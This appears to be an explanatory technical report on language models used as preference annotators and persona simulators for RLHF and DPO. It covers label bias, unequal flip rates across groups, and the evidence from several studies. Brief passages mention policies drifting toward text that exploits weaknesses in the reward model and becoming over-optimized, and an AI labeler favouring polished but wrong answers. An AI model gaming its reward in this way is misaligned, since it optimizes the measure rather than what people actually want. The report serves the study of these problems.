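# AI simulators as preference annotators: accuracy, bias and unequal error across people

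## How preference labels train a model, and how another model can supply them

A large language model first trains on a huge body of text, learning to continue any passage it receives. It is then fluent and knowledgeable but not yet a good assistant, so developers add further training stages, together called post-training. One of these stages uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt someone prefers, either as a choice or as a probability.

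Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to imitate (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the responses of various models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only with the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the president might have changed since its last update. The participant preferred the longer answer. The label consists of the prompt, the two responses and that choice. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or, unless the dataset stores this separately, any information about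 who made it.

For years people supplied these labels, but increasingly another language model does, either as an AI labeler or as a simulator. An AI labeler judges by a general standard of quality and doesn't represent anyone in particular. A simulator judges as a specified person or group would, based on a profile of their demographics, stated values, past judgments or some mixture of these.

### From labels to a trained policy

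Researchers call the model in training the policy. There are two common routes from labels to a better policy, and both usually rest on the same assumption about how choices arise, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The reward r(x, y) is a hidden score for how good response y is as an answer to x. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula gives 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 for a lead of one point, and about 0.95 for a lead of three. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

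The older route trains a separate reward model. Developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with a component that produces a single number. They then train it so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data, which means minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy (usually the model before this stage). Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can drift toward text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model.

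*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The method, DPO for short, starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best policy π* takes the probability that the reference policy π_ref gives to a response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

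$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are too many possible responses to list. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry uses only that difference. DPO therefore puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains on the labels directly. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.1. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the winning response by five relative to the reference policy and lowered that of the losing response by five. The gap is ten, multiplying it by β gives one, and the implied probability that the winner is preferred is again 0.73.

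The reward in these formulas, r(x, y), does not depend on the person, so a policy trained this way on pooled labels is a shared policy that answers everyone alike. A conditioned policy needs an extra input that represents the person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one of each on the PRISM ratings. They used ordinary DPO for the shared policy. For the conditioned policy, they gave each participant ten learned vectors, placed in front of the prompt, and minimized a weighted sum of two DPO losses. One loss used that participant's vectors, and the other used a generic set that also serves newcomers.

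### Making a label by machine

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* how a model can label preferences. They used models from Google's PaLM 2 family as labelers, without training them for the particular task. The labeler's input begins with instructions. In the short version, they tell the model that it is an expert rater and ask which summary is better. In the long version, they define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a manual for human raters would. Worked examples may follow. The input then gives the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with text such as "Preferred Summary=", so the labeler only has to fill in a digit.

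Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one, rather than simply recording the digit. In a variant, the labeler first writes a comparison of the two responses, and the researchers add that text to the prompt before asking for the digit. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, reports that written reasoning followed by a choice is now more common.

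The order of the responses can change an AI labeler's preference. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and asked again, their largest labeler favored the same position both times in 18% of cases, and their smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest mostly favored the first position and the smallest the second. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B, an open model released in 2025, judge each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and took the majority vote. On average, about 92% of the votes on a pair of chat responses and 88% on a pair of summaries matched the majority. This measures how consistent the labeler is but, as they point out, not whether people would agree with it.

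The annotating model's preference can be stored as a hard or soft label. A hard label records only which option won, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much in training as one of 0.99. A soft label records the probability itself, and the reward model learns to reproduce it. Lee and colleagues kept soft labels, while Banerjee and colleagues kept hard ones and threw out the few hundred pairs whose votes tied.

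### One comparison, labeled twice

This worked example uses a pair of responses from Lambert. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The blunt response tells them they will be fine and should practice the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking. The warm response calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. The probabilities and the profile below are invented for illustration.

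The AI labeler is asked which response is more helpful and honest. It gives the warm response a probability of 0.70 when the blunt one comes first and 0.84 when the order is reversed, which suggests that it favors whichever response comes first. Averaging the two gives a soft label of 0.77, and the hard label is "warm". A reward model that fitted the soft label exactly would score the warm response about 1.2 points above the blunt one, because σ(1.2) is roughly 0.77.

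A simulator gets the same prompt and two responses, but different instructions. Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it was a participant in an evaluation, gave it a real participant's demographics and that person's own description of how an AI should behave, and asked it to judge solely by personal preference. (Their simulators ranked four conversations at a time, which gives six pairwise labels per ranking.) Suppose the profile describes a 58-year-old electrician who has written that he wants short, direct answers and doesn't want a machine to comfort him. The two orders now give the warm response probabilities of 0.25 and 0.35, which average to 0.30. The hard label is "blunt", and the fitted reward is now about 0.85 points higher for the blunt response.

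The two labels contradict each other, but both may be correct because they answer different questions. The AI labeler's answer is correct if it meets a general standard, or in practice if it matches the verdict of a pool of human raters. The simulator's answer is correct only if this electrician would have chosen the same response. He might have preferred the warm response, because he wants brief answers about wiring but not about his nerves. In that case the simulated label is the opposite of his own, even if it fits his profile well. The flip rate is the probability of this happening, and estimating it requires some real judgments from him or people like him.

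A profile can be built from a person's past labeling work instead of demographics and self-descriptions. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that model judges follow consensus preferences and ignore how individual evaluators differ. They showed a model one evaluator's earlier judgments, the reasons that person gave afterwards, and records of how they had used the labeling interface.

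Banerjee and colleagues used random personas to vary their synthetic user messages, but the model that judged the responses received only the conversation and the two candidates. Using personas elsewhere in the pipeline does not make the judge a simulator, so this report calls it an AI labeler.

### Where the practice came from and how common it is

The practice entered large-scale training with *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The aim was to train an assistant to avoid harm without evading questions, using no human labels for harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model criticized and revised its own answers, and later judged which of two answers was better according to a principle. One motive was speed, since changing the objective no longer required a new round of human labeling. Another was to find out whether AI systems could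 help supervise other AI systems. *Constitutional AI* calls the second half of the procedure "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues note that the reward model still learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. Their study compared the two sources directly and found that they produced policies of similar quality.

By September 2026, Lambert was calling RLAIF "a default method" in post-training, with too many examples to list easily, and recommending AI feedback as the first thing a newcomer should try. Among open recipes, NVIDIA's Nemotron models learn from a mix of human preferences, bought from the data company Scale AI, and feedback from language models. The large laboratories disclose less. Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI and revise the constitution, according to Lambert, while OpenAI has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies, which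 is a closely related method. These accounts don't show how many labels at the leading companies come from machines. Human labels also seem to keep their value, since companies often treat their stock of them as a competitive advantage.

These recipes describe AI labelers. Simulators are easiest to find in research on personalized models. Kirk and colleagues observe that public studies in this area typically evaluate a method with simulated users rather than the people it is meant to serve.

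Lower cost explains much of the spread of model-supplied labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human-labeled pair, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier Anthropic project. Their synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 for chat and $0.0194 for summaries, including the writing of the conversations, which makes a human-labeled pair about 130 times as expensive as a synthetic chat pair. Nearly all of the cost of a chat pair goes on the 32 votes, so a single vote costs around three hundredths of a cent. In 2023 Lee and colleagues had estimated six cents for a model label and 67 cents for a human one, a ratio of about eleven. A simulator costs somewhat more than these figures, because somebody still has to collect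 the profile from a person.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether machine-made labels are "accurate" can mean at least three things, and the evidence answers them differently.

The usual way to judge an AI labeler is by its average accuracy, measured by how often its labels match human labels across many comparisons or how well they reproduce the overall ranking of several models. A developer who wants a single policy for a broad public has some reason to use this measure.

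Accuracy can also be measured for each person. A simulator that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time for nine people in ten and only 45% of the time for the tenth, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, simulators given the participants' own conversations reproduced the overall standing of four models with a correlation of 0.99. But they identified a given participant's favorite in only 40% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing, while participants' own ratings agreed with their ranking 69% of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This helps explain how labels that are accurate on average can still cause trouble later, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset but mistakes that lean the same way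 for the same kind of person don't.

Label accuracy does not settle what the trained policy reflects. Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on AI labels matched held-out human choices less often than those trained on human labels, but the finished policies did about as well or better with human evaluators. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared how closely models' answers to questions about values matched those of people in different countries after training on human-annotated or GPT-annotated preferences. The human labels preserved that match more consistently, but did not reliably make it more equal across countries.

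## What unequal label error does to the learned preference, in theory

A simple model shows how label errors affect a policy. It contains one prompt, two responses and several groups of people who may disagree about which response is better. In a given group, a share q of people prefer response 1. A simulator labels the pair on behalf of each person, and e is its flip rate for that group. We assume for now that the errors are random, meaning the simulator is as likely to misjudge someone who prefers response 1 as someone who prefers response 2.

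### How random errors shrink a group's vote

Labels for response 1 come from people who prefer it and got a correct label, a share (1 − e)q, and from people who prefer response 2 and got a wrong one, a share e(1 − q). The share of labels for response 1 is therefore:

$$s = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

$$s - 0.5 = (1-2e)(q - 0.5)$$

The group's margin, q − 0.5, is its distance from an even split. Random errors with flip rate e multiply the margin by (1 − 2e), so 80% of the margin remains at a flip rate of 10%, 30% at 35%, and none at 50%. A flip rate of 35% has the same effect as replacing 70% of the group's labels with coin tosses, because half of the tosses would be right by chance.

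When a developer pools the labels, each group contributes its shrunken margin in proportion to its share of the population, w:

$$s_{\text{pool}} - 0.5 = \sum_g w_g\,(1-2e_g)\,(q_g - 0.5)$$

A group's effective voting weight is thus w(1 − 2e). Two groups of the same size can have very different effective weights if the simulator labels one group's preferences more accurately.

### Two groups and a reversed majority

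Suppose two groups each make up half of the population. In group A, 80% of people prefer response 1, and in group B only 10% do. Overall, 45% prefer response 1, so response 2 has a narrow majority. The simulator flips 10% of group A's labels and 35% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share preferring response 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 35% | 22.5% on average |
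| Share of labels for response 1 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Effective voting weight | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Now 56% of the labels favor response 1. Group B started with a larger margin than group A, 0.40 against 0.30, but label error reduces B's margin to 0.12 and A's only to 0.24. This changes the balance between the groups as much as if A outnumbered B by eight to three.

Training then magnifies the change. Take a DPO policy that fits the label shares exactly and starts from a reference policy that gives both responses the same probability. The DPO formulas in the previous section imply:

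$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the policy raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power. Accurate labels give odds of (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 0.13, so the policy produces response 1 about 12% of the time. The simulated labels give odds of (0.56/0.44)¹⁰, or about 11, so it produces response 1 about 92% of the time. A difference of 11 percentage points in the labels therefore changes how often people see response 1 by 80 points. A larger β would reduce this effect, and at β = 1 the policy would reproduce the label shares, 45% and 56%.

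An equal flip rate could not have reversed the majority. If e is the same for everyone, the pooled margin is (1 − 2e) times the true one, so for any e below 50% it shrinks but keeps its sign. Giving both groups the average rate of 22.5% would put the label share at about 0.47 and the policy's probability of response 1 at about 25%. The average flip rate is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. With group A's rate fixed at 10%, the majority reverses once group B's rate passes 20%. A reversal also requires the groups to disagree, because if most people in both preferred the same response, no combination of random flip rates below 50% could reverse the result.

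The simulator's errors cannot be detected from the simulated labels alone. Group B's label share of 0.38 fits a group in which 10% prefer response 1 and the simulator errs 35% of the time, but it also fits 20% with an error rate of 30%, or 38% with no errors. Reversing every preference and replacing e with 1 − e produces identical labels, so even a method that combines evidence from many comparisons must assume that the labels are right more often than wrong. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which uses the same flip formula in materials science, notes that the flip rate is identifiable only below one half.

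### Errors that lean toward a default person

Simulators may also err in a consistent direction. Suppose that in a share d of cases, the simulator ignores the profile and answers as some default person would, and that this default person prefers response 1 with probability q₀. Then:

$$s = (1-d)\,q + d\,q_0$$

Random error is the special case in which the default person is equally likely to choose either response, with q₀ = 0.5 and d = 2e. Random flips at a rate below 50% cannot reverse a group's majority, but errors that favor one response can. If q₀ is 0.8 and d is 0.6, the share of group B's simulated labels that favor response 1 is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, even though 90% of the group prefers response 2.

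Random and directional errors can have the same overall flip rate but different effects on the label share. In this example, about 44% of group B's labels are wrong if the default answer is independent of what the person wants. Random errors at that rate would have left the label share at about 0.46, still a majority for response 2. The directional errors shift the share further because they affect 48% of the members who prefer response 2 but only 12% of those who prefer response 1. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula, with a separate flip probability for each direction.

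Group A resembles the default person, so its labels give an overall share of 0.80 for any value of d. About 19% of its members' labels would still be wrong, but these errors cancel out within the group, so an audit that compares only group totals can miss them.

Errors can also depend on a response feature unrelated to the true preference. For example, a simulator might tend to choose the longer answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this with synthetic data by concentrating label flips along such a feature. When 40% of the labels were flipped, none of the methods compared recovered the direction of the true preference.

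### What shared and conditioned policies lose

A shared policy learns only from the pool, so random error reduces group B's influence. Its members get response 1 most of the time because their votes counted for less. Directional error makes this worse by adding votes for response 1. With d = 0.6 for both groups, the pooled share rises to 0.66, and the shared policy with β = 0.1 almost always produces response 1.

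A policy conditioned on a person's group can fit each group's labels separately, so one group's labels no longer affect what the policy learns about another. Random error then does little harm in this model. Only 38% of group B's labels favor response 1, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives the group's members that response less than 1% of the time. At β = 1, it would give them response 1 in 38% of cases instead of 10%. The policy learns which response the group prefers, but the errors make the preference look weaker than it is, so a developer needs more labels to detect it.

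With directional error, the conditioned policy instead learns to treat a group according to other people's preferences. From a label share of 0.52 for response 1, the policy learns to give group B that response about 69% of the time, although 90% of its members prefer the other one. Collecting more labels from the same simulator doesn't help, since the share would only converge on 0.52. Personalization at the time of use can't fix this either, because the policy has learned the wrong preference for group B's profile.

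### What changes with more than two responses

These calculations assume a single pair of responses, independent errors, so that one wrong label doesn't make the next more likely, and full coverage, meaning that the pair has plenty of labels and the policy can fit their shares exactly. Real datasets often contain only one label per pair, and the policy has to generalize from related prompts. If a simulator interprets a profile incorrectly, it may also repeat the mistake on every label it gives for that person.

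When there are only two responses to rank, pooled training follows the majority. With more than two, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a term from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to DPO, where the ranking applies to how much training raises each response's probability relative to the reference policy.

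The effective weights also apply in this setting if a group's flip rate, e, is the same for every pair. The group's contribution to each Borda count, measured from one half, then shrinks by the same factor (1 − 2e). If everybody has the same flip rate, the ranking doesn't change.

However, random errors can change the ranking even within one group if some pairs are harder to label than others. Suppose the group's members prefer response a to b 55% of the time, a to c 90% of the time, and b to c 85% of the time. Response a then has the highest Borda count. If the simulator randomly flips 30% of the labels comparing a and c but labels the other two pairs perfectly, the share of labels favoring a over c falls to 66%. Response b then overtakes a in the Borda ranking, although a still beats both b and c head to head.

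A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of people and three responses, where each type has a different favorite. Raising the third response's frequency in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the two favorites, even though nobody's preferences change. Infinitely many labels wouldn't prevent this. In another of their examples, one type strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. DPO favors the medium summary, even though the long and short ones have a higher average reward.

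### What the theorems on noisy labels guarantee

Published theory is fairly reassuring about random errors, provided that there is a single true preference to recover. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes one hidden reward and a known flip rate e below 50%, and proves guarantees for a version of DPO with a corrected loss, which a later section explains. The bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), and the number of labels needed for a given quality of policy grows roughly with the square of that. Group A, with a flip rate of 10%, would need about 1.6 times as many simulated labels as it would if the labels were clean. Group B, with a flip rate of 35%, would need about 11 times as many, which is around seven times as many as group A for the same guarantee.

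Ordinary DPO has no such correction, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that noisy labels distort the log-odds it learns from. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a separate classifier. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

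In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study DPO and related methods without any correction for label noise. They measure error by how often the trained model misranks a new pair. They prove that this error stays close to zero up to some flip rate below 50%, as long as the examples that call for opposite answers are clearly separated in the model's internal representation. With more data, the tolerable flip rate moves closer to 50%. At exactly 50%, the model does no better than chance. When the two kinds of example overlap more, the number of labels needed to keep errors low rises sharply with the flip rate.

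This robustness arises partly because label errors shrink the margin on each pair well before they reverse the preference. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this pattern in real reward models. Deliberately flipping labels moved the models' confidence toward 0.5 before it reduced their accuracy.

These theorems don't protect a minority in a pool, because they compare the trained model with one clean preference that everybody shares. In the example with two groups, the pooled majority reverses even with infinitely many labels and both flip rates well below 50%.

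### Limits of a single reward

Pooling labels can fail people even when every label is correct. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observe that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how often each group supplies labels. They prove a lower bound on the distance between this pooled reward and a group's own reward. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data, and to a measure of how much the group differs from the others. A similar lower bound applies to the reward the group loses under the final policy. The result concerns shares of people, but unequal flip rates reduce a group's influence in a similar way.

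In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes, and a single reward model learned from the pooled labels. When the groups were the same size, the reward model was right on 67% of test pairs for one group and 70% for the other. When one group was twice as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%. Accuracy for the larger group was about 72% in both cases. Label errors did not cause this drop, since the study treated the simulator's labels as correct.

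Comparisons also carry limited information about how much people care. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by one point of utility and the other 30% dislike it intensely. Standard reward training chooses the majority's option, however strongly the minority objects. This happens because the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve, so once someone is almost certain to choose a response, caring even more about it barely changes their labels. The paper shows that, for a common type of data, training gives more weight to people whose choices are uncertain than to people whose choices are firm. It proposes a different loss that recovers the average person's ranking, but only if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

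No training method can solve this completely using anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify which response has the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how costly the missing information can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. Their result depends on how closely people's choices follow their utilities, written here as b to avoid confusion with DPO's β. Someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one with probability σ(b), which is 99% for b = 5. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

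$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the flip rate.) For b = 5 the formula gives about 2.5, so the policy may deliver only 40% of the possible average utility. In the proof, a small minority gets a great deal of utility from one response, and the majority finds every other response very slightly better. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison comes out even, which means the labels can't show which response has the highest average utility.

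Some methods do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that standard reward training and DPO have a distortion of at least roughly b when b is large, even when the policy is not tied to a reference policy. If the policy must stay close to the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially in b or have no upper bound, depending on how the developer chooses the comparison pairs. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

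A policy conditioned on the type of person can avoid part of the problem. Suppose two types of people are equally common, and each gets a utility of 1 from their own favorite response and 0 from the other's. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average utility of one half, but a policy that distinguishes the types can give each its favorite and yield 1. The example comes from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which also presents a method that matches the minimum distortion for every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

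The gain depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. The guaranteed distortion approaches 1, the ideal, when nearly all members of a group share a favorite. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the old worst case remains when group membership is unrelated to preferences. Their guarantees also assume that the comparisons reflect the users' own utilities, which labels based on a default person's preferences would not.

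### Aggregation remains a choice even with accurate labels

Even if a developer knew every person's reward function exactly, a shared policy would still need a rule for combining them, and researchers disagree about which to use. Chakraborty and colleagues favor maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. In their experiments, the resulting policy beat the base model in 60% of comparisons for the smaller group, compared with 45% for ordinary training on data with a ten-to-one ratio between the groups.

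Shirali and colleagues object that this rule needs information that comparisons don't supply. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't detect when all of one person's rewards rise by the same amount, yet that rise can change who counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this problem, and they regard the plain average as the natural choice.

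The average also depends on how each person's rewards are scaled, which *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats as a serious problem. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's ideal policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest average, and there is no universal scale for comparing how much different people care. The paper therefore studies rules that use only each person's ranking of the possible policies, including Borda count, approval voting and a rule that lets a given percentage of people veto the same percentage of policies. The Bradley–Terry model sets a scale by assigning larger rewards to people who choose more consistently. This amounts to assuming that consistent people care more, but a person may choose inconsistently because they are tired.

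The choice of rule also determines the effect of unequal error. If we treat each group in the earlier example as a single noisy chooser and estimate its reward separately, accurate labels show group A favoring response 1 by 1.39 points and group B favoring response 2 by 2.20, so the average favors response 2. With flip rates of 10% for group A and 35% for group B, those margins shrink to 1.05 and 0.49, and the average favors response 1. Estimating separate rewards doesn't prevent the reversal, because the errors make group B's preference look weaker than group A's.

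Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group moves the result the other way. If we set the reward of each group's less preferred response to zero and ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, accurate labels lead to response 2 in 39% of cases and the noisy labels lead to it in 68%. The noisy labels make group B appear to gain little each time it gets its favorite, so the rule provides it more often.

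## Labels compared with those of pooled human raters

Most studies of machine labels compare them with labels from a pool of human raters and don't estimate a flip rate for each person. On a choice between two responses, random guessing would match the human label 50% of the time, and people comparing chat responses often agree with each other only about two thirds of the time. A machine labeler's agreement rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate at which humans agree with each other.

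### AlpacaFarm and the imitation of a crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap substitute for crowdworkers for use in developing training methods. They wrote 13 prompts for three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts varied in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. They instructed GPT-4 to prefer long responses in one prompt and short ones in another. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, which halves every margin according to the formula in the previous section. None of the prompts included a profile, so these were AI labelers rather than simulators, even though their variety imitated that of a crowd.

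Without the added flips, the labels matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker matched it 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. But Dubois and colleagues had screened the crowdworkers. The 16 they kept, out of 34 applicants, had all agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. The researchers later dropped a worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This kind of selection raises agreement between people and the model, and it can remove people with unusual preferences as well as careless ones.

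Dubois and colleagues wanted AI labels mainly to predict which training methods would work best with human labels. They trained and evaluated the methods once with each kind of label, and added several existing models to the comparison. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Without the models they had not trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

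They also wanted to reproduce over-optimization, in which a policy's reward keeps rising during training but people's opinion of its answers peaks and then falls. This happened with human labels and with the noisy labels from the 13 prompts. It never happened with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher relying on those would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

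The difference came mostly from the random flips. A single crowdworker's label differed from the majority of other crowdworkers' labels 35% of the time. The figure was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the varied prompts and 43% after the flips. Using 13 prompts without flips didn't produce over-optimization. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization, so the resemblance to human data is partly the result of tuning.

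Training on the noisy labels, which were more realistic, also produced a worse policy. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on human labels to Davinci003 in 55% of comparisons, compared with 50% for the policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 43% for the one trained on the noisy labels. The model before this stage of training scored about the same as the last of these, at 44%. Adding noise to imitate a crowd's inconsistency is useful for testing methods, but developers have no reason to do it when they want a good policy.

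### Agreement and policy quality in RLAIF vs. RLHF

Lee and colleagues measured how often their largest labeler chose the same response as human raters in three tasks, using several versions of the prompt.

| Labeler's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
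| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task raised agreement with human raters by less than three percentage points over the simplest prompt. Adding examples to the prompt helped only with harmlessness, and using eight examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Model size mattered much more. Agreement on summaries was 78.0% for the largest model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest.

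The labeler's 78% agreement is above the 73–77% that earlier researchers estimated between people on the same summary dataset, but this comparison probably favors the labeler. Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater felt highly confident, and those pairs are probably easier than average.

The policies trained on AI labels and on human labels performed about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model in 71% of comparisons for summaries and 63% for dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. When the two were compared directly, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. It was also more harmless. Evaluators judged 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels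 and 64% for the starting model. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

Even the smallest labeler, which disagreed with human raters on 37% of the summary pairs, produced labels good enough to train a policy that evaluators preferred to the starting model 68% of the time. That fits the theory if most of its errors were random. But when Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the AI labels matched human ones, the policy with the better labels won significantly more often. All these evaluations pooled the evaluators' verdicts, so they don't show whether some evaluators consistently preferred the human-labeled policy.

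### Agreement by type of prompt

An average over many prompts can hide tasks on which the labels are useless. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label pairs in Chinese and English, then asked people to check 500 pairs from each main category. The labels were right 78% of the time for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

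After training on these labels, the policy won more pairwise comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its responses that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. Its style had improved, but its correctness had declined. Li and colleagues then changed the procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT first compared each response's final answer with a known correct answer, then judged the reasoning only among correct responses. Label accuracy rose to 80% and 82%, and a policy trained on the new labels, along with extra data on harmful prompts, gained 2.1 points in satisfaction over the starting model. The evaluation used only 240 prompts, so the drop amounts to about eleven responses and the gain to about five.

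Today's models can solve problems of this kind, so the finding of weakness in mathematics is out of date, but tests on much newer models still show unevenness across tasks.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a rater

A match rate alone doesn't show whether a labeler is good enough, because there is no agreed passing score. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical rule for deciding this. It requires at least three human raters and some 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater matches more of the remaining raters. With three raters, if the model and the two remaining raters chose response 1 and the excluded rater chose response 2, the model does better on that item. If the model and the excluded rater do equally well, the item counts for both.

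The researcher repeats this for every rater. The model beats a rater if its success rate is significantly higher than the rater's success rate minus an allowance for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for running several tests at once. The rule assumes that the raters' collective judgment is the best available approximation to the truth.

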